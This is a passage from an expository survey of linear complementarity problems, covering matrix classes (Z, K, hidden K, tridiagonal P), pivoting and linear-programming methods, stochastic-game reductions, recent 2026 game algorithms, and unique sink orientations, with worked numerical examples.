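If c is zero or negative, we can write w_t as a negative constant minus nonnegative multiples of the other variables. Then w_t is negative for every z ≥ 0 with w_S ≥ 0, so the linear inequalities themselves have no solution. For example, take M = [[1, −2], [−2, 1]] and q = (−1, −1). Firm 1 enters with z₁ = 1, and w₂ becomes −3. Each unit of z₂ then requires two more units of z₁, which lower w₂ by 4 while z₂ raises it by 1, so w₂ stays negative.

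The argument fails if M has positive off-diagonal entries. In the Cournot market with M = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and q = (−9, −3), suppose firm 2 enters first and produces 3/2. When firm 1 enters, setting both slacks to zero gives outputs (5, −1), so firm 2 has to leave.

The method also finds the smallest solution. Any z' that satisfies the linear inequalities has M_S z'_S ≥ −q_S. Multiplying by M_S⁻¹, which has no negative entry, gives z'_S ≥ z_S. The final z is therefore at most as large as z' in every coordinate, which makes it the least element of the feasible region. *On Solving Linear Complementarity Problems as Linear Programs* (Cottle and Pang, 1976) credits Tamir with proving that Z-matrices are exactly the matrices for which every nonempty feasible region has a least element that solves the LCP.

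### K-matrices and simple pivoting

A K-matrix is a Z-matrix that is also a P-matrix. Testing for the second property, which is hard in general, is easy for a Z-matrix. Cottle and Pang list three equivalent conditions from a paper by Fiedler and Pták:

- all principal minors are positive,
- M⁻¹ exists and has no negative entry,
- Mx > 0 for some x > 0.

K-matrices arise in optimal stopping problems. Suppose an investor holding an option in state i can exercise it and receive s_i, or wait, in which case the state changes to k with probability p_ik and later payments are discounted by a factor γ < 1. The option's value v_i is the larger of s_i and γ Σ_k p_ik v_k. Let z = v − s be the gain over exercising now, and w = v − γPv the loss from waiting. Both are nonnegative, and in every state at least one of them is zero. With M = I − γP, we have w = Mz + Ms, so this is an LCP with q = Ms. The off-diagonal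 entries of M are zero or negative and each row sums to 1 − γ, so Mx > 0 for the vector x of ones, and M is a K-matrix. Pricing an American put option, which the holder may exercise at any time, leads to LCPs of this kind.

Chandrasekaran's method has to start at z = 0. Simple principal pivoting can start from any set S. It sets w_i = 0 for i in S and z_i = 0 for the others, solves for the remaining variables, then moves an index with a negative variable into or out of S. Repeating these steps can cycle for some P-matrices. But Foniok, Fukuda and colleagues (2008) proved in *Pivoting in Linear Complementarity* that for a K-matrix the method takes at most 2n pivots from any start and at most n from z = 0, whichever negative variable is chosen at each step.

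Convergence is fast because every pivot raises z. If index j enters because w_j is negative, z_j rises from zero. If j leaves because z_j is negative, z_j rises to zero. In both cases the slacks of the other indices in S stay at zero, so their variables rise or stay the same, as in Chandrasekaran's method. Once an index enters, its z_j stays positive, so it never leaves. Each index can therefore leave at most once and enter at most once. *Combinatorial Characterizations of K-matrices* (2009) derives the fast convergence by a purely combinatorial argument.

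### Hidden Z-matrices and a single linear program

Since the least element of a region also has the smallest sum of coordinates, we can solve an LCP with a Z-matrix by minimizing Σz_i over the feasible region. In 1976 Olvi Mangasarian extended this idea to matrices that become Z-matrices after a change of variables. M is a hidden Z-matrix if there are Z-matrices X and Y and nonnegative vectors r and s with

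MX = Y and Xᵀr + Yᵀs > 0.

Every Z-matrix is one, with X = I, Y = M, r = e and s = 0. Mangasarian proved that if the feasible region isn't empty, every solution of the linear program

minimize p·z subject to z ≥ 0 and Mz + q ≥ 0, with p = r + Mᵀs,

solves LCP(M,q).

Cottle and Pang explain the theorem in terms of least elements. The conditions imply that X is invertible, so we can write z = Xv. The constraints become Xv ≥ 0 and Yv + q ≥ 0, and the objective becomes p·z = t·v, where t = Xᵀr + Yᵀs is positive.

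1. No row of X or Y has a positive entry off the diagonal. So if v and v' satisfy the constraints, their coordinatewise minimum does too. In each row, the positive coefficient multiplies either v_i or v'_i, and the terms with negative coefficients have become no more negative than they were at that point.
2. The cost is at least −s·q, so the linear program has a minimum v̄. For any other feasible v', the coordinatewise minimum of v̄ and v' can't cost less than v̄. Since t is positive, v̄ ≤ v'.
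3. Suppose that z_i and w_i were both positive at v̄. We could then lower v̄_i a little, since this doesn't lower any other z_j or w_j. But v̄ is the least feasible point.

The Cournot market belongs to this class even though all entries of its matrix are positive. For two firms, take

```
M =  [ 2  1 ]      X =  [  2  −1 ]      Y =  [ 3  0 ]
     [ 1  2 ]           [ −1   2 ]           [ 0  3 ]
```

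With r = 0 and s = (1/3, 1/3), we get p = (1, 1). If q = (−9, −6), the linear program minimizes z₁ + z₂ subject to 2z₁ + z₂ ≥ 9, z₁ + 2z₂ ≥ 6 and z ≥ 0. The vertices are (0, 9), (4, 1) and (6, 0), and the one with the smallest sum, (4, 1), is the equilibrium. It has the smallest total output at which no firm wants to produce more. The same holds for n firms, because the inverse of their matrix is I − eeᵀ/(n + 1), which is a Z-matrix.

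The choice of p matters. Minimizing z₁ + 3z₂ instead gives (6, 0), which violates complementarity because z₁ = 6 and w₁ = 3 are both positive. Any p with Xᵀp > 0 works, which here means that neither entry of p is as much as twice the other.

Cottle and Pang also show that M is a hidden Z-matrix if each diagonal entry is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Let A be M with each positive off-diagonal entry replaced by zero, and let B be M with each off-diagonal entry replaced by minus its absolute value. Then X = A⁻¹B works, and solving Xᵀp = e gives a suitable p. The matrix of ones, which describes the Cournot market at d = 1, is not a hidden Z-matrix, although its LCP always has a solution.

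### Hidden K-matrices

A hidden K-matrix is a hidden Z-matrix that is also a P-matrix. *A Strongly Polynomial Reduction for Linear Programs over Grids* (Klaus, 2014) gives a simpler test. M is a hidden K-matrix exactly when MX = Y for some Z-matrices X and Y that both have only positive row sums. These conditions are linear in the entries of X, so a linear program can find X or show that none exists. Klaus knew of no way to find X in strongly polynomial time, but the linear programming algorithm of November 2026 does so.

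Hidden K-matrices describe the problems of a single decision maker with two actions in each state. Suppose the actions have rewards r₁ and r₂ and transition probabilities P₁ and P₂, and let v be the best discounted value. Then

w = (I − γP₁)v − r₁ and z = (I − γP₂)v − r₂

are the losses from taking the first or the second action now. Both are nonnegative, and in every state one of them is zero. Eliminating v gives an LCP with M = (I − γP₁)(I − γP₂)⁻¹, so Y = I − γP₁ and X = I − γP₂. Mangasarian's program then minimizes a positively weighted sum of the values v_i, subject to each being at least as large as both actions would give. Klaus shows that, after a change of units, every hidden K-matrix has this form. These models are called discounted Markov decision processes. Klaus also shows how to convert one with any number of actions into one with two actions per state.

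Simple pivoting is not always fast on hidden K-matrices. According to Klaus and Miyata (2018), in *Enumeration of PLCP-orientations of the 4-cube*, it is as hard as solving linear programs whose feasible region is shaped like an n-dimensional cube. Each vertex of the cube corresponds to a set S, and a pivot moves along an edge to a vertex with a lower objective value. The path never returns to an earlier vertex, but it can be exponentially long, as in Klee and Minty's examples.

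If Mᵀ rather than M is a hidden K-matrix, Lemke's algorithm needs at most n + 1 pivots with the right covering vector d. *Linear complementarity problems solvable by a polynomially bounded pivoting algorithm* (1985), by Pang and Chandrasekaran, covers this class. Let X be the matrix associated with Mᵀ, and choose d so that Xᵀd > 0. By Klaus's results, we can write d = Mu + s for every set S, with u positive on S, s positive outside S, and both zero elsewhere. When S is the set of indices with z_i > 0, lowering z₀ by h raises z by hu and lowers w by hs. The positive z_i only rise and the positive w_i only fall, so each z_i enters the basis at most once, which gives the bound.

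The Cournot matrix is symmetric, so this applies to it with d = e. When k firms are producing and a tax on all firms falls by h, each of the k firms raises its output by h/(k + 1), and no firm that has started producing stops.

### Nearly triangular matrices

If firms are located along a road and each competes only with its nearest neighbours, M is tridiagonal, with nonzero entries only on the diagonal and directly next to it. More generally, M is lower Hessenberg if row i has no nonzero entry beyond column i + 1. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for the Tridiagonal and Hessenberg P-Matrix Linear Complementarity Problem* (Gärtner and Sprecher, 2018) solves both cases by dynamic programming when M is a P-matrix.

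Let B(k) be the set of positive variables in the solution of the LCP formed by the first k rows and columns. (If a variable and its slack are both zero, a tiny change to q breaks the tie.) Let ℓ + 1 be the last index up to k that is not in B(k). Rows 1 to ℓ contain no variable after z_{ℓ+1}, and z_{ℓ+1} is zero, so these rows form an LCP of their own. That LCP has only one solution, whose positive variables are B(ℓ). Hence

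B(k) = B(ℓ) ∪ {ℓ + 2, …, k},

or B(k) = {1, …, k} if no index is missing. Once we know the earlier sets, there are only k + 1 candidates for B(k), and we can test each by solving linear equations.

For example, take three firms with

```
M =  [ 2  1  0 ]      q =  [ −4 ]
     [ 1  2  1 ]           [ −3 ]
     [ 0  1  2 ]           [ −4 ]
```

Alone, firm 1 produces 2, so B(1) = {1}. With two firms, the candidates are {1}, {2} and {1, 2}, and only {1, 2} gives a solution, with outputs 5/3 and 2/3. With three firms, the candidates are {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. The solution is (2, 0, 2), so B(3) = {1, 3}, and firm 2 stops producing when it has two neighbours instead of one.

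The algorithm needs at most n(n + 1)/2 tests. With ordinary Gaussian elimination this takes O(n⁵) operations, which Gärtner and Sprecher say is certainly not the best possible. Checking whether a Hessenberg matrix is a P-matrix is also easy. If a set of indices has gaps, the corresponding principal submatrix is block triangular, with one block for each run of consecutive indices. So we only need to check that the n(n + 1)/2 principal minors on consecutive indices are positive.

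To show that earlier methods did not already cover these problems, Gärtner and Sprecher searched by computer and found the tridiagonal P-matrix

```
M =  [  36  −81    0    0 ]      q =  [  1 ]
     [ 147   16  −74    0 ]           [  1 ]
     [   0  114   28  171 ]           [ −1 ]
     [   0    0  −33   72 ]           [  1 ]
```

On this LCP, simple pivoting can go from the empty set to {3}, {3, 4}, {2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2}, {2} and back to the empty set, switching an index whose variable is negative at each step. M is not a hidden Z-matrix, because if it were, every pivot would lower the objective value of a linear program and no such cycle could exist. Its transpose, also a tridiagonal P-matrix, is not in Pang and Chandrasekaran's class, since otherwise M would be a hidden K-matrix.

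The method does not extend to rows that reach two columns past the diagonal. The first rows then separate from the rest only if two consecutive variables are zero, and the number of index sets that never omit two consecutive indices grows exponentially. Gärtner and Sprecher left open whether some other method solves the problem in polynomial time when the bandwidth is fixed.

### Few variables per constraint

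Introducing variables for partial sums turns any LCP into one where each row of M has at most three nonzero entries. The problem is NP-hard even with two per row (see the opening section), but Sumita and colleagues can solve it in O(n³ log n) time if the two entries in each row always have opposite signs.

In the easy case, the positive entry in a row of M can be off the diagonal, so M need not be a Z-matrix. The feasible region still has a least element, because no inequality has more than one positive coefficient, but this element may not solve the LCP. If z_i and w_i are both positive at the least element, then z_i is positive at every feasible point, so w_i must be zero in every solution. We can then add the inequality w_i ≤ 0, which also has at most one positive and one negative coefficient, and compute the new least element. We do this at most once for each index.

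Take the example of Sumita and colleagues, with

```
M =  [ −1  1 ]      q =  [ −2 ]
     [ −2  1 ]           [  3 ]
```

The least element is z = (0, 2), where w = (0, 5). Since z₂ and w₂ are both positive, we add the constraint w₂ ≤ 0, and the least element becomes (5, 7), where w = (0, 0). A faster version finds the positive variables without computing the least element each time, which reduces the total time to O(n³ log n). If all entries are 0, 1 or −1, computing the least element is a shortest-path problem, and the total time falls to O(n² log n).

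With two entries of the same sign, we can encode an NP-complete problem in which exactly one of three 0–1 variables z₁, z₂ and z₃ must be 1. We introduce y₁ = 1 − z₁ and pair it with the slack 1 − z₂ − z₃, then do the same for z₂ and z₃.

- If z₁ = 0, then y₁ = 1, so the slack must be zero and exactly one of z₂ and z₃ is 1.
- If z₁ = 1, the slacks 1 − z₁ − z₃ and 1 − z₁ − z₂ are nonnegative only if z₂ = z₃ = 0.

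Without complementarity the signs would matter much less, since polynomial-time algorithms exist for all systems of linear inequalities with two variables each.

### Solving from signs alone

Economists often know the signs of a model's entries but not their exact values. Kakimura (2006), in *Sign-Solvable Linear Complementarity Problems*, calls an LCP sign-solvable if the signs of the entries of M and q alone determine which variables are positive in the solutions. The Cournot market is not sign-solvable, because whether the less efficient firm produces depends on the size of its cost.

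Kakimura's method applies when no diagonal entry of M is zero. It searches for rows of M and q in which all nonzero entries have the same sign.

- If row i has no negative entry, then z_i = 0. Otherwise w_i would be positive, since m_ii is.
- If row i has no positive entry and q_i = 0, every variable that appears in the row is zero.
- If row i has no positive entry and q_i < 0, there is no solution.

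We delete these rows and the columns of the variables that must be zero, and repeat until every remaining row has entries of both signs. If no rows remain, z = 0 is the solution. Otherwise, the LCP is sign-solvable if the signs of the entries in the remaining table, which includes the column for q, are enough to determine whether each of its largest square submatrices is singular. In that case, the remaining variables are all positive, and Gaussian elimination gives their values.

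For example, take the signs

```
M =  [ +  +  0 ]      q =  [ + ]
     [ −  +  0 ]           [ − ]
     [ +  −  + ]           [ − ]
```

The first row has no negative entry, so z₁ = 0. In the remaining rows, z₂ must be positive to offset the negative q₂, and the third row requires z₃ to be positive. So the solution has the signs (0, +, +) whatever the magnitudes of the entries. Checking whether an LCP is sign-solvable takes O(n²) time, and finding the signs takes time proportional to the number of nonzero entries.

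### Conditions, methods and running times

For most of these classes, we can test in polynomial time whether a matrix belongs.

| Class | Condition | Method | Running time | Polynomial test for membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | no positive off-diagonal entry | Chandrasekaran's pivoting | n pivots, O(n³) | yes, from the signs |
| K | Z and P | any simple pivoting | 2n pivots from any start | yes, from M⁻¹ |
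| hidden Z | MX = Y with X, Y in Z and Xᵀr + Yᵀs > 0 | Mangasarian's linear program | one linear program, given X, r and s | easy to verify once X, r and s are known |
| hidden K | hidden Z and P | Mangasarian's linear program | two linear programs, one to find X | yes, by linear programming |
| transposed hidden K | Mᵀ is hidden K | Lemke's algorithm with a suitable d | n + 1 pivots, given d | yes, by linear programming |
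| Hessenberg P, including tridiagonal P | P, and zero beyond one column past the diagonal | dynamic programming | O(n⁵) | yes, n(n + 1)/2 determinants |
| one nonzero entry per row | as named | direct | O(n) | yes |
| two nonzero entries per row | at most one positive and one negative in each row | repeated least elements | O(n³ log n) | yes |
| sign-solvable | nonzero diagonal, and signs of M and q that fix the signs of the solutions | deleting rows with entries of one sign | O(n²) to test, O(n³) to solve | yes |

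## P-matrix problems, stochastic games and the open question

If M is a P-matrix, LCP(M,q) has exactly one solution for every q. Interior-point methods find it quickly when the handicap number κ is small, and the methods of the last section find it when M has one of several special structures. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for every P-matrix. Much of the interest in finding one comes from games in which two opponents take turns moving a token between states, because these games reduce to P-matrix problems. In 2026 several groups found much faster algorithms for the games, but these don't solve the P-matrix problem because the reduction only turns games into LCPs, not LCPs into games.

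### A discounted game as an LCP

In a turn-based stochastic game, a token moves between n states. Each state belongs to one of two players, the maximiser or the minimiser, and the owner of the current state chooses an action. The action determines the reward that the minimiser pays to the maximiser and the probability of moving to each possible next state. In a discounted game, a reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where γ < 1 is the discount factor.

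Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that every state i has a value v_i, meaning that from i the maximiser can guarantee an expected total of at least v_i and the minimiser can keep it to at most v_i. In a turn-based game, both players can do this with a positional strategy, which picks the same action every time the token is in a given state.

Suppose that each state has two actions, with reward vectors r₁ and r₂ and matrices P₁ and P₂ of transition probabilities. Let w_i be what the owner of state i loses by taking the first action now and playing optimally afterwards, and let z_i be the loss from the second action. With a diagonal matrix D that has 1 for the maximiser's states and −1 for the minimiser's,

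w = D((I − γP₁)v − r₁) and z = D((I − γP₂)v − r₂).

No loss is negative, and the better action in each state has a loss of zero, so w and z are complementary. The second equation gives v = (I − γP₂)⁻¹(Dz + r₂). Substituting this into the first gives LCP(M,q) with

M = D(I − γP₁)(I − γP₂)⁻¹D and q = D(I − γP₁)(I − γP₂)⁻¹r₂ − Dr₁.

Gärtner and Rüst (2005) published a reduction of this kind for simple stochastic games, and Jurdziński and Savani (2008) published one for discounted games without chance. Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen (2013) showed in *The complexity of interior point methods for solving discounted turn-based stochastic games* that Jurdziński and Savani's reduction also works with random transitions. If one player owns every state, M is a hidden K-matrix, and one linear program solves the problem. With two players, D flips the sign of every entry linking states with different owners,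 and the argument for the linear program fails.

For example, let γ = 1/2. In state 1 the maximiser can move to state 2 for a reward of 0 or stay for 1. In state 2 the minimiser can move to state 1 for 0 or stay for 2. With w for the loss from moving and z for the loss from staying,

- w₁ = v₁ − ½v₂ and z₁ = ½v₁ − 1,
- w₂ = ½v₁ − v₂ and z₂ = 2 − ½v₂.

The equations for z give v₁ = 2 + 2z₁ and v₂ = 4 − 2z₂, so w₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and w₂ = z₁ + 2z₂ − 3. In matrix form,

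```
M =  [ 2  1 ]      q =  [  0 ]
     [ 1  2 ]           [ −3 ]
```

This is the Cournot matrix again. The solution is z = (0, 3/2) with w = (3/2, 0), so the values are 2 and 1. The maximiser stays in state 1, and the minimiser moves from state 2 to state 1.

M is a P-matrix for every such game. Take any nonzero x and let y = (I − γP₂)⁻¹Dx. Then x = D(y − γP₂y) and Mx = D(y − γP₁y). Let i be the state where |y_i| is largest. The i-th entries of P₂y and P₁y are averages of entries of y, so subtracting γ times either one from y_i can't change its sign. So x_i and (Mx)_i are nonzero and have the same sign. Every nonzero x has such an i, which is equivalent to M being a P-matrix.

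### Averages, targets and parity

In a mean-payoff game, the maximiser tries to maximise the long-run average reward per step instead of the discounted total. In the example, the average is 1 from either state. For any γ, the discounted values are 1/(1 − γ) and γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying them by 1 − γ gives 1 and γ, which both tend to 1 as γ → 1.

Zwick and Paterson used this limit to reduce deterministic mean-payoff games to discounted ones. If the rewards are integers of absolute value at most W, then (1 − γ)v_i differs from the average by at most 2nW(1 − γ). The average is a fraction with a denominator of at most n, so γ = 1 − 1/(4n³W) is enough to identify it. If transitions are random, γ may have to be exponentially close to 1, even with only one random state and one player.

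Parity games, which computer scientists use to verify programs, reduce to deterministic mean-payoff games. In a simple stochastic game, which Anne Condon introduced, the next move is random at some states, there are no rewards along the way, and the maximiser tries to reach a target state. Andersson and Miltersen proved in 2009 that simple stochastic games are polynomial-time equivalent to discounted and mean-payoff games with random transitions.

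For all these games, deciding whether the value of a state is at least t is in both NP and coNP. The certificate is an optimal positional strategy for one of the players. Once we fix it, only the other player has choices left, and linear programming finds the best ones.

In a discounted game, we can find optimal strategies from the values by choosing actions that attain the value of each state. This doesn't work when the payoff is a long-run average. Suppose the maximiser can either stay in state 1 and receive 0 or move to state 2, which gives 1 per step forever. Both states have value 1, so staying once doesn't lower the average if the maximiser moves later, but staying forever gives an average of 0. According to *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (2026), knowing the values does not make it any easier to find optimal strategies.

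### Algorithms that slow down as γ approaches 1

The oldest method is value iteration, which starts with any guess for v and repeatedly replaces each v_i with the best payoff the owner can get if the guess is right. In the example, starting from (0, 0) gives (1, 0), (3/2, 1/2) and (7/4, 3/4). Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

Strategy iteration instead maintains a positional strategy for the maximiser. It computes the minimiser's best reply and the resulting values, switches the maximiser's action wherever the other action would yield more, and repeats. If the maximiser in the example starts by moving, the minimiser replies by moving too, and both values are 0. Staying in state 1 would yield 1, so the maximiser switches. The values become 2 and 1, and no further switch helps.

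*Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games* (Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick, 2010) bounds the number of rounds that strategy iteration takes. For a fixed discount factor γ, the bound depends only on the numbers of states and actions, not on the size of the rewards.

For interior-point methods we need κ. In the notation of the proof above, scale y so that its largest entry has absolute value 1. The product x_i(Mx)_i is at least (1 − γ)² at the state where |y_i| = 1. At any other state it has the form (y_i − γp)(y_i − γp') for two averages p and p' between −1 and 1, so it can't be below −γ². Therefore

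1 + 4κ ≤ (n − 1)γ²/(1 − γ)²

whenever the right side is at least 1. A simple game comes close to this bound. In states A and B both actions stay put, and in each of the other n − 2 states one action leads to A and the other to B. With y = 1 at A, −1 at B and 0 elsewhere, two products are (1 − γ)² and the rest are −γ². Hence 1 + 4κ is at least (n − 2)γ²/(2(1 − γ)²), which for n = 10 and γ = 0.99 makes κ about 9,800. Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen proved that the largest κ over all games with n states is of order n/(1 − γ)².

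With two actions per state, the bounds, up to constant factors, are:

| Method | Number of steps | Work per step |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | (L/(1 − γ)) log(1/(1 − γ)) | one pass over all actions |
| Strategy iteration | (n/(1 − γ)) log(n/(1 − γ)) | a one-player game |
| Interior point, 1991 analysis | n^1.5 L/(1 − γ)² | a linear system |
| Interior point, Ma and colleagues | n^1.625 L/(1 − γ) | a linear system |

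The square-root bound of 2026 gives interior-point methods the same dependence on 1 − γ as strategy iteration, though not the same dependence on L. At γ = 0.99, 1/(1 − γ)² is 100 times as large as 1/(1 − γ).

κ is large in the simple game partly because of the scale of the slacks. Multiplying the slacks of the n − 2 states by a small enough positive number makes M positive semidefinite without changing the solution. We can also solve the game without any algorithm, by comparing the values of A and B.

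None of these bounds is polynomial when γ is part of the input, because a γ with a hundred digits can make 1/(1 − γ) as large as 10^100. Pivoting can also be slow. *Linear Complementarity Algorithms for Infinite Games* (Fearnley, Jurdziński and Savani, 2009) describes Lemke's algorithm as a change in the rewards, where z₀ is a penalty on one of the two actions in every state. In the example, a penalty of 3 on moving makes the minimiser indifferent in state 2, since staying gives a total of 4 and moving gives 3 + ½·2. As the penalty falls to zero, the minimiser switches to moving and the maximiser keeps staying, so one switch is enough. But the paper also constructs deterministic games on which Lemke's algorithm makes exponentially many switches. This result depends on a particular covering vector, so another choice might be fast.

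### The algorithms of 2026

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI released a deterministic algorithm that solves mean-payoff games in quasipolynomial time. A second OpenAI preprint covers games with random transitions. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gives the running time of that preprint's algorithm as 2^O((log L)²) bit operations for finding the states whose value is nonnegative. With L = 1,000 and a constant of 1 in the exponent, this is about 2^99, so the result is of theoretical interest, though the exponent grows far more slowly than L.

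In November 2026, Lu and his co-authors went further with an algorithm that solves a mean-payoff game with k random states and a graph of size N in N^O(2^k) arithmetic operations, whatever the rewards and probabilities are. For any fixed k, it is strongly polynomial. With k = 0, it solves every deterministic mean-payoff game, and therefore every parity game, in polynomial time.

The core of the method solves deterministic discounted games in a number of operations that doesn't depend on γ. It keeps a strategy for each player, and these strategies give a lower bound L_i and an upper bound U_i on each value.

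1. In the worked game, let the maximiser start by moving and the minimiser by staying. A maximiser who always moves can be held to L = (0, 0), and a minimiser who always stays may have to pay U = (2, 4). The largest gap between the bounds is 4.
2. Take the midpoint y = (1, 2) and compute a correction u, whose entries may not exceed a quarter of the gap. Each u_i has to satisfy a version of the value equations, cut off at 1 and −1. Here u = (1, −1/2), and the best actions in these equations are to stay in state 1 and to move in state 2.
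3. Switch an action only if the corrected estimate y + u proves an improvement even after an error of 1. In state 1, 1 + 1 − 1 is above the lower bound of 0, and in state 2, 2 − 1/2 + 1 is below the upper bound of 4. Both players switch.
4. The new bounds are both (2, 1), so the game is solved.

Each round at least halves the gap. Halving alone would take more rounds for longer numbers, but Lu and his co-authors show that all possible positive gaps lie in polynomially many ranges, and that crossing each range takes polynomially many halvings. The hard step is computing u, for which they adapt a construction from another OpenAI preprint. They remove random states one at a time, which is why the exponent grows like 2^k.

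The P-matrix problems that come from deterministic games are therefore solvable in polynomial time, including those on which Lemke's algorithm takes exponentially many pivots. If the number of random states is unrestricted, the best known bound is still quasipolynomial.

Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, reached quasipolynomial time by a route that uses less of the structure of games. Value iteration applies a function that shrinks distances by the factor γ, if we measure the distance between two vectors by their largest difference in any coordinate. Such a function is a contraction in the maximum norm and has exactly one fixed point, which for a game is the vector of values. Repeated application takes about 1/(1 − γ) steps for each factor by which we want to reduce the error. The new algorithm finds a point within ε of the fixed point of any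 such function in d dimensions in

(log(1/((1 − γ)ε)))^O(log² d)

operations and evaluations of the function.

The algorithm keeps a box that contains the fixed point and shortens every side by an eighth in each round, so about 104 rounds make each side a million times shorter. For each coordinate, it has to decide which end to cut, and the choice matters only if the fixed point lies in the eighth next to one end. To decide, it splits the coordinates into a narrow half and a wide half, fixes one half at the centre of the box and solves the smaller problem for the other, then swaps the halves and repeats. The answers are reliable only if the fixed point is extremely close to an end, so the algorithm takes a majority vote over the answers for many boxes, which extends this reliability to the full eighth.

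This also approximates the values of Shapley's original games, in which both players choose at the same time.

### Why fast game algorithms don't settle the P-matrix problem

An algorithm for P-matrix problems would also solve the games, but an algorithm for the games applies to a P-matrix problem only if that problem comes from a game. The new algorithms rely on properties that an arbitrary P-matrix may not have.

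For instance, we can try to solve an LCP by repeatedly replacing each z_i by the larger of 0 and z_i − w_i/m_ii. In the Cournot market with two firms, this means that each firm chooses its best output given the other's last output. An error in one firm's output leads to an error half as large in the other's, so the map is a contraction. The same holds whenever each diagonal entry of M is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, but we could already solve those LCPs with a single linear program. Now take the P-matrix

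```
M =  [ 1  3  0 ]      q =  [ −1 ]
     [ 0  1  3 ]           [ −1 ]
     [ 3  0  1 ]           [ −1 ]
```

The solution is z = (1/4, 1/4, 1/4), but the map replaces z₁ with the larger of 0 and 1 − 3z₂, so an error of 0.01 in z₂ becomes an error of 0.03 in z₁. Soleymani and Farina list simple stochastic games, parity games and mean-payoff games among the consequences of their algorithm, but not the P-matrix problem. In November 2026, Ma and colleagues still wrote that no polynomial-time algorithm for the P-matrix problem is known.

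### NP-hardness would imply NP = coNP

Nimrod Megiddo proved in 1988 that the P-matrix problem can't be NP-hard unless NP = coNP. The argument is the same as for two-player games. If we could translate logical formulas into P-matrix problems, the solution for an unsatisfiable formula would be a short proof that it is unsatisfiable.

The translation produces only P-matrices, so checking this proof doesn't require testing whether M is a P-matrix, which is coNP-complete. When M is not guaranteed to be a P-matrix, the task is to find either a solution or a nonpositive principal minor, and we can check either answer in polynomial time. The argument doesn't apply to LCPs in general, because some have no solution and no known method gives a short proof of this in every case.

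Deciding whether z₁ is positive in the solution of a P-matrix problem is in both NP and coNP, because the solution is unique and so serves as a certificate for either answer. For two-player games, by contrast, deciding whether some equilibrium uses every strategy on a list is NP-complete.

### Orientations of the cube

For each set S of coordinates, set w_i = 0 for i in S and z_i = 0 for the others, and compute the remaining n variables. The 2ⁿ sets are the vertices of an n-dimensional cube, with an edge between any two sets that differ in a single index i. In 1978 Stickney and Watson gave each edge a direction, away from the set at which the variable for i is negative. This works because, as Klaus and Miyata show with Cramer's rule, if M is a P-matrix, the variable for i has opposite signs at the two ends of the edge. (We assume that no variable is exactly zero.)

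The solution of the LCP is the sink, the only vertex without an outgoing edge. Each face of the cube also has exactly one sink, because fixing some of the choices leaves a smaller P-matrix problem. An orientation with this property is a unique sink orientation. The three-by-three example gives:

| S | Variables for 1, 2 and 3 | Edges lead to |
|---|---|---|
| empty | −1, −1, −1 | {1}, {2}, {3} |
| {1} | 1, −1, 2 | {1, 2} |
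| {2} | 2, 1, −1 | {2, 3} |
| {3} | −1, 2, 1 | {1, 3} |
| {1, 2} | −2, 1, −7 | {2}, {1, 2, 3} |
| {2, 3} | −7, −2, 1 | {3}, {1, 2, 3} |
| {1, 3} | 1, −7, −2 | {1}, {1, 2, 3} |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | none |

Simple pivoting follows the edges, and with a bad pivot rule it can cycle forever through {1}, {1, 2}, {2}, {2, 3}, {3} and {1, 3}.

Unique sink orientations let us find the solution without visiting all vertices. In a square (n = 2), looking at two opposite corners reveals the direction of all four edges, so we can reach the sink by looking at no more than three vertices. Szabó and Welzl proved in 2001 that shrinking each square formed by two of the coordinates to a single point, and keeping only the edges at its sink, gives another unique sink orientation with n − 2 dimensions. Each removal of two dimensions multiplies the number of vertices we look at by three, so the total is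 about 3^(n/2), or 1.73ⁿ. They improved this to 1.61ⁿ, and Rote found a randomised method that takes 1.438ⁿ.

P-matrices give only some of these orientations. Up to symmetry, the three-dimensional cube has 19 unique sink orientations, of which 17 come from P-matrices and 16 from linear programs. Klaus and Miyata found that in four dimensions, 6,910 of the 14,614 come from P-matrices. An algorithm for P-matrices might exploit the difference, but no one has found a purely combinatorial description of the orientations that come from P-matrices.

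Orientations that come from games have no cycles. In *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm*, Zwick (2026) takes the maximiser's positional strategies as vertices and assumes the minimiser always plays a best reply. When the maximiser switches one action, either no value falls or no value rises, and the edge points towards the better strategy. Each step along a path therefore leads to a better strategy without lowering any value, so the path can't return to its start.

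For cubes without cycles there is a much faster randomised method, which Hansen and Zwick (2026), in *An improved randomized algorithm for finding sinks of Acyclic Unique Sink Orientations*, call Random-Facet:

1. From the current vertex, pick one of the n coordinates at random and freeze it.
2. Find the sink of the remaining face, which has n − 1 dimensions, by the same method.
3. If the edge in the frozen coordinate leads out of this sink, follow it and continue from there. Otherwise the sink of the whole cube has been found.

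The second search looks as expensive as the first, but it is usually much smaller. Number the vertices so that every edge leads to a higher number, and rank the n faces that contain the starting vertex by the numbers of their sinks. If the algorithm picked the face with rank i, it leaves through a vertex with a number higher than anything in the faces ranked 1 to i, and it can never enter them again. This settles i coordinates, so n − i dimensions remain. Since i is random, the expected number of vertices visited satisfies

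F(n) = F(n − 1) + (F(0) + F(1) + … + F(n − 1))/n, with F(0) = 1,

which is at most e^(2√n). Hansen and Zwick lowered the exponent to about √(2n) by also searching for other faces that the path can still reach, which gives the algorithm up to 2n faces to choose from instead of n. For n = 100, without the lower-order terms, the bounds are:

| Orientation | Bound | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| any, checking all vertices | 2ⁿ | 1.3 × 10^30 |
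| any, deterministic | 1.61ⁿ | 5 × 10^20 |
| any, randomised | 1.438ⁿ | 6 × 10^15 |
| without cycles, Random-Facet | e^(2√n) | 5 × 10^8 |
| without cycles, Hansen and Zwick | e^√(2n) | 1.4 × 10^6 |

The last two rows don't apply to P-matrix problems in general, since their cubes can have cycles. A polynomial bound for all unique sink orientations would solve the P-matrix problem and give a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The linear programming consequence was a reason to think such a bound was out of reach, until OpenAI found a strongly polynomial algorithm in November 2026.

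### A single path to the solution

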